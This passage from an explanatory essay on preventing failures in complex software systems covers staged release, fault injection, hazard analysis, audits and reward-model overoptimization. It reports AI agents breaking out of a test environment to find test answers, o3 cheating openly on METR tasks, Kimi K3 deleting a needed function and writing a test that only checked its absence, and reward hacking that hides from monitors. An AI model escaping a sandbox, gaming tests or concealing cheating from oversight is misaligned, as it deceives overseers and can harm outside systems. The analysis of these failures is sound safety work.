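However, a trial can expose only the gaps it contains. A simulated pharmacy built from the stock program's records would have no crushed boxes, for the same reason that a simulated attack at Thule would have had no moon. The trial also has to be contained, so that exposing a gap doesn't harm anyone outside it. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

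Somebody must also recognise the exploit. METR considered it fortunate that o3 cheated so openly. The model described its methods, and the programs it wrote usually failed in obvious ways. Even so, when METR tried two ways of finding cheats on the same set of runs, each missed cases that the other found. METR also warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating will reward cheating that the monitor can't detect. It suggests using the monitor to find the flaw in the scoring code, then fixing it. If obvious cheating stopped after a round of penalties, METR would want to check more carefully, because the model might only have learned to hide it.

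## Which measures reduce the risk

The software company could add a record for loans and a status for damaged boxes to the pharmacy's stock program in a few days, which would prevent another shortage of the same kind. But Wu found that checks added after a failure mostly prevent the same failure from recurring, so people who run such systems also need measures that act on the underlying mechanisms. All of these measures take money or effort, and for several the best evidence is a company's account of its own success.

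### Removing unused parts

Deleting unused code reduces complexity directly, and would have prevented Knight Capital's losses from Power Peg. But it is hard to establish that nobody uses a piece of code. Google has a system that maps which pieces of software depend on which, finds libraries that no finished program includes, and sends each proposed deletion to an engineer for approval. Norman (2023) reports that the system submits over 1,000 deletions a week and has removed nearly 5% of Google's C++ code. The map can't show whether anyone still runs a finished program, such as a tool written for a single data transfer. Meta's *Automating product deprecation* (2023) describes a similar system that deleted more than 100 million lines in five years.

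These figures measure deletions, which are only a proxy for failures avoided. The work is also ongoing. *Code Improvement Practices at Meta* (2025) reports that more than 14% of the company's code changes are explicitly meant to improve existing code.

AI agents might make this easier, but they still make many mistakes. *RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 200 tasks drawn from 34 Python projects. Each task put back old code that the developers had deleted, which made working tests fail. An agent then had to find and remove the old code, which averaged 257 lines across 16 files. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, removed 76% of the old lines on average but got every test to pass in only 23% of the tasks. All seven models sometimes broke things that had worked, in 115 of 1,400 runs altogether. In one case, Kimi K3 deleted a function that the program still needed, then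 wrote a test that checked only that the function was gone. Uber's agents had the narrower job of removing obsolete switches, and people reviewed their changes.

### Releasing changes in stages

Suppose an update crashes every server within five minutes. A company with 10,000 servers could install it on 1% of them first, watch for ten minutes, and have a program restore the old version if errors rise. The update would then crash 100 servers instead of 10,000.

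Staged release works less well for rare faults. If an update makes each server fail about once in 1,000 hours, watching 100 servers for an hour gives only a 10% chance of seeing a failure, but 10,000 servers would have about ten failures an hour. Staged release also misses faults that occur only under unusual conditions, which is why Microsoft's gateway defect went undetected during several weeks of gradual installation.

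Slack's *Deploy Safety* gives some of the best available figures. In 2023, the company found that its own changes triggered 73% of the incidents that affected customers. It aimed to detect bad releases before they reached 10% of its servers and to reverse them automatically within ten minutes. By January 2025, the hours of customer impact were down 90% from their peak in early 2024, and they dropped sharply after automatic reversal began.

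The 90% probably overstates the effect. Slack measured from its worst quarter, and an unusually bad quarter tends to be followed by a better one anyway. Impact also fell early in the programme, when the only change was that managers had told engineers about the programme. Building automatic monitoring took a quarter, and checking that its alerts matched real harm to customers took another. Each project took three to six months to show its full effect.

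Cloudflare already released software in stages before its outage of November 2025, but it sent configuration changes everywhere within seconds. The same practice caused another outage on 5 December, which affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes the fixes. Most configuration changes now spread gradually, and software that receives a file it can't read keeps using the last good one. Cloudflare expects that the faulty file from November would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. Gradual release is slower, which matters when a change is meant to stop an attack in progress.

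Companies can also limit how far a failure spreads by dividing their customers among separate copies of a service. Cloudflare does this for one of its main services and updates the copy for non-paying customers first. Amazon uses a refinement called shuffle sharding. If eight servers work in four fixed pairs and one customer's requests crash a pair, a quarter of the customers lose service. With shuffle sharding, the company spreads its customers evenly over all 28 possible pairs, so only 1 in 28 loses both servers, and the others can continue on at least one. Separate copies need more spare capacity, though, and they don't help if the same bad update reaches all of them at once.

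### Testing combinations and causing faults on purpose

Tests need to vary several things together to find interaction failures. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) shows that 13 tests can cover every combination of values for any three of ten on/off settings, while covering every combination of all ten takes 1,024. It also reports on ten projects in which two teams tested the same application, one choosing tests in its usual way and the other using a tool that covered every pair of values. The teams with the tool found 2.4 times as many defects per hour and 13% more defects in total. However, Justin Hunter, a co-author who ran the comparison, heads a company that sells such tools.

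*Can Pairwise Testing Perform Comparably to Manually Handcrafted Testing*, by the independent researchers Charbachi, Eklund and Enoiu, compared pair tests with tests engineers had written by hand for 45 train-control programs and found no such advantage. In 64% of the programs, the pair tests detected artificial faults as well as the handwritten tests did, but on average there were more pair tests and they exercised slightly less of the code. The engineers were working to a strict railway safety standard, so their tests may have left little room for improvement.

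Pair testing also takes preparation, but it may save work overall. Lockheed Martin tried combination testing in eight aerospace projects and initially estimated that it could cut the cost of planning and designing tests by up to 20%, according to NIST.

Fault injection means breaking part of a system on purpose to see whether the rest keeps working. Netflix, which pioneered the practice, might measure how many videos customers start per second, predict that the number will hold steady if one server fails, and then shut a server down. Testing on the live service gives the most realistic result but can cause an outage, so engineers try to limit the impact. At Amazon, delaying one of the three enactors might have exposed the flaw behind the October 2025 outage.

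There is little good evidence of how much fault injection helps. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 articles by practitioners, 32 of them from companies that sell fault-injection tools. Choosing which faults to inject is also difficult, because they can combine in so many ways. *FastFI* (2026) mentions a method, in use at Netflix, that searches for the smallest combinations of faults that would cause a failure.

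Wu tests safeguards by deliberately breaking something to confirm that the relevant check detects it. Wu learned that this was necessary from 67 checks that had never worked. People also need practice. In April 2026, more than 200 Cloudflare staff rehearsed getting into their own systems when an outage has disabled the usual ways in.

### Hazard analysis of a control loop

Combination tests and fault injection can cover only conditions that somebody has thought of. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Leveson and colleagues, helps analysts think of more. They first decide which losses to prevent, then draw the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller acts on a process and receives feedback about its state. In the pharmacy, the stock program is the controller, the insulin in the refrigerator is the process, an order to the wholesaler is the control action,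 and the stock records are the feedback.

An action can be unsafe in four ways:

| Type of unsafe action | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't act when it should | The program places no order although few sellable boxes remain |
| It takes a wrong or inadequate action | It orders too few boxes, or the wrong insulin |
| It acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order | It orders too late for the boxes to arrive before the branch runs out |
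| It stops too soon or continues too long | It keeps repeating a large order after demand has fallen |

Analysts then ask how each unsafe action could arise. The controller's rule may be wrong, its feedback may be wrong or missing, its action may never reach the process, or the process may not respond as expected. For the first row, asking about feedback leads to the question "When could the records show boxes that we can't sell?" A pharmacist could quickly answer that by mentioning shelf 99 and the crushed boxes.

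*The Evolution of SRE at Google*, an article published by USENIX, describes a real failure of this kind. Google has a program that reduces the computing quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. In 2021 the program received far too low a figure for one critical service and calculated a new quota well below what the service needed. It waited several weeks before applying the cut so that somebody could object. But nobody was notified that the cut was pending, and it caused a significant outage when it took effect. Engineers had paid close attention to how the program calculated quotas, but much less to where its information came from.

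Google says that analyses taking a few engineer-weeks each have found hundreds of scenarios that could lead to trouble. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot study in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". People who favour the method made that judgement in hindsight, but an analysis of this size costs little compared with a major outage.

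The larger difficulty with STPA is the expertise it requires. Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, reports that only about half of those who registered for the first three-day workshop attended, and that most people who took the workshop never tried the method on their own systems. STPA can also overload its users with requirements. For a system as complex as helicopter operations, it can produce a few thousand, which someone then has to rank by importance, according to *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025).

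### Unknown values, reasons and appeals

A program can't avoid gaps in its records, but it can keep track of some of them. If the pharmacy's staff could mark boxes as "unknown", the program could keep two totals, one of definitely sellable boxes and one that also includes the doubtful ones. For the insulin, these would be 0 and 12. A rule that reorders when the lower total is below ten would have ordered more. The pharmacy would have extra stock whenever doubtful boxes turned out to be fine, and the status would help only if someone doubted whether a box was sellable and marked it.

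Programmers also have to decide what every calculation should do with a missing value. In Cloudflare's outage of February 2026, a clean-up program sent a request containing an empty value, and the server treated that value as meaning every address block. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, report that the program withdrew 25% of the blocks that customers had brought to Cloudflare. It withdrew them gradually, so engineers could stop it before it reached the rest. The faulty program was part of Cloudflare's effort to make changes safer. The company now plans to make its request format stricter and to halt any process that withdraws addresses unusually fast.

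Giving people the reasons for a decision based on their records tells them what to check, and the person affected may be the only one who knows what is missing. A claimant who is told not only that they owe A$6,630 but also that the department assumed an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight can look for payslips that show otherwise. Such errors are common enough to be worth looking for. In a 2012 study by the US Federal Trade Commission, 1,001 people checked their credit reports with expert help. About a quarter found an error that might matter, and 13% had their credit score changed after disputing one.

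An appeal then needs to reach somebody with the authority to overrule the record. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans within the US public insurance programme for older people. In 2023, patients and doctors appealed only 11.7% of these plans' refusals to approve treatment in advance, according to the health research organisation KFF, but the plans wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals that were appealed. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the other refusals can't all have been as doubtful. Appeals can correct errors, but a system that relies on them will leave many in place, because most people don't appeal.

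Appeals take staff time and delay decisions. They are more useful if each successful appeal leads someone to look for similar cases. The tribunal rulings against Robodebt cancelled individual debts, but the department kept using the same method for everyone else.

### Fewer alarms

Two documents guide alarm systems in industrial plants. An association of companies that use industrial equipment first published its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999, and the International Society of Automation followed with a standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009. Under ISA-18.2, a signal counts as an alarm only if it needs a timely response from an operator. Staff check every alarm against this definition by writing down what could go wrong, what the operator should do and how long they have.

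EEMUA 191 suggests that an operator can comfortably handle an average of one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation. ISA-18.2 treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood. Before the explosion at Milford Haven, two operators faced alarms at a rate of 250 every ten minutes, or 125 per operator, which is over twelve times that threshold.

Deborah Whalen and colleagues reported in 2014 that a heart unit at Boston Medical Center cut its audible alarms by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000, without buying new equipment. Many of the original alarms were heart-rate warnings that stopped by themselves. The staff changed the alarm limits and turned some warnings into alarms that a nurse had to attend to each time. The researchers found no harm to patients from missed events, but the trial covered a single unit for a short time, and harm from a missed alarm is rare enough that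 such a trial could easily fail to detect it.

The main drawback is the work of reviewing the alarms, since a large plant can have thousands. For the pharmacy, this would be a small job. If the wholesaler sent each branch only the notices that require action on medicines the branch stocks, and 12 of the 300 remained, an assistant could read them in two minutes instead of 50.

### Several measures, random audits and early stopping

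Head office could make "orders closed" harder to game by adding other measures, such as complaints and repeat requests for the same medicine. Staff who close unfilled orders would then score worse on those measures. This works only if the measures have different weaknesses. In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues trained language models against several reward models, giving weight to the lowest scores, and found that this greatly reduced reward hacking. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in the same year that some reward hacking remained because all the reward models made the same mistake. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had found shared mistakes in programs written by different students.

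A random audit measures the real outcome for a small sample. Suppose head office phones 60 customers a month, chosen at random from the closed orders, and asks whether they got their medicine. If staff had closed 5% of orders without filling them, the chance of reaching at least one such customer would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Staff can't concentrate on the audited orders, because nobody knows in advance which orders will be chosen.

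In a randomised experiment published in 2007, the economist Benjamin Olken tested audits on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated what the materials should have cost, to measure how much money had gone missing. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% cut the missing share of spending by about eight percentage points. It also led officials to give more of the jobs to their relatives, which the audits were less likely to penalise. Audits are expensive, and they too can miss some problems.

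Stopping early limits the pressure on a proxy. The classic evidence is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton let a large reward model play the part of the true judge. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose, peaked and fell. When the language model wrote n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the true score fitted the formula

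true score = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model, and d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n measures how far the selection has shifted the answers from the model's usual ones. The peak is at d = α/2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| Answers compared | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
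| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Comparing six answers gives about three quarters of the possible benefit, so stopping well before the peak loses little of it. For reinforcement learning, the formula was d(α − β ln d), which also has a peak. Larger reward models and more training data raised the true score that optimisation could reach.

In 2025 Hadi Khalaf and colleagues proposed a way to choose how many answers to compare before stopping, and found that it reduced reward hacking in tests that included mathematics and reasoning. *Correlated Proxies* instead tested penalising a system for moving away from a trusted way of working, in simulations that included traffic control and insulin dosing. This worked better when the penalty depended on the situations the system brought about than when it depended only on the system's individual actions.

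Maier and colleagues object that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. Gao and colleagues could see it because their experiment had a true judge. Elsewhere, random audits can partly replace that judge. If the pharmacy's figure for closed orders keeps rising while the share of audited customers who got their medicine starts to fall, head office has passed the turning point and should stop rewarding the figure.

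### AI models as inspectors and provers

AI models can now search for hidden faults on a scale that human reviewers can't match. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the web browser Firefox in two weeks. That April, Mozilla released Firefox 150, which fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by the newer Claude Mythos Preview. Many such flaws would otherwise have stayed hidden until an attacker found them. But people still have to install the patches, and the surge of patches in November 2026 showed that this work can overload an organisation. The surge probably also caused some outages.

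AI reviewers can also apply lessons from past failures to every new change. Cloudflare has written its engineering standards as short rules, and AI agents now check its entire codebase against them. One rule forbids code that crashes instead of handling an error, as Cloudflare's did in November 2025. Cloudflare says the rules would have stopped both of its 2025 outages at the review stage. That is likely, but it wrote the rules with those outages in mind, so this is weaker evidence that they would prevent the next one.

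Proofs can find faults that reviewers and tests miss. Bernardi and colleagues cite a bug in Amazon's DynamoDB that had passed extensive design review, code review and testing before engineers found it with formal methods. The main obstacle to using proofs has been the labour they require. In 2009, researchers proved the correctness of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, and the proof and its tools took them around 20 person-years. Ten AI agents have since written lean-zip and proved it correct, which suggests that the labour required is falling fast. A computer checks each step, so users don't have to trust the AI model that wrote the proof.

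The user still has to trust that the right theorem was chosen. A program that copied every file unchanged would satisfy lean-zip's theorem about recovering the original file without compressing anything. An AI agent rewarded for finished proofs would have reason to prefer statements that are easy to prove, and a proof checker would accept the proofs.

AI models can help people choose which theorem to prove, for example by listing what a theorem leaves out or describing a useless program that would satisfy it. Someone who knows the program's purpose still has to judge the answer. For example, an agent could prove today that a pharmacy's stock program correctly adds up the stock on its shelves. For the theorem to be more useful, a pharmacist would have to explain that a box in another town can't fill a local order.
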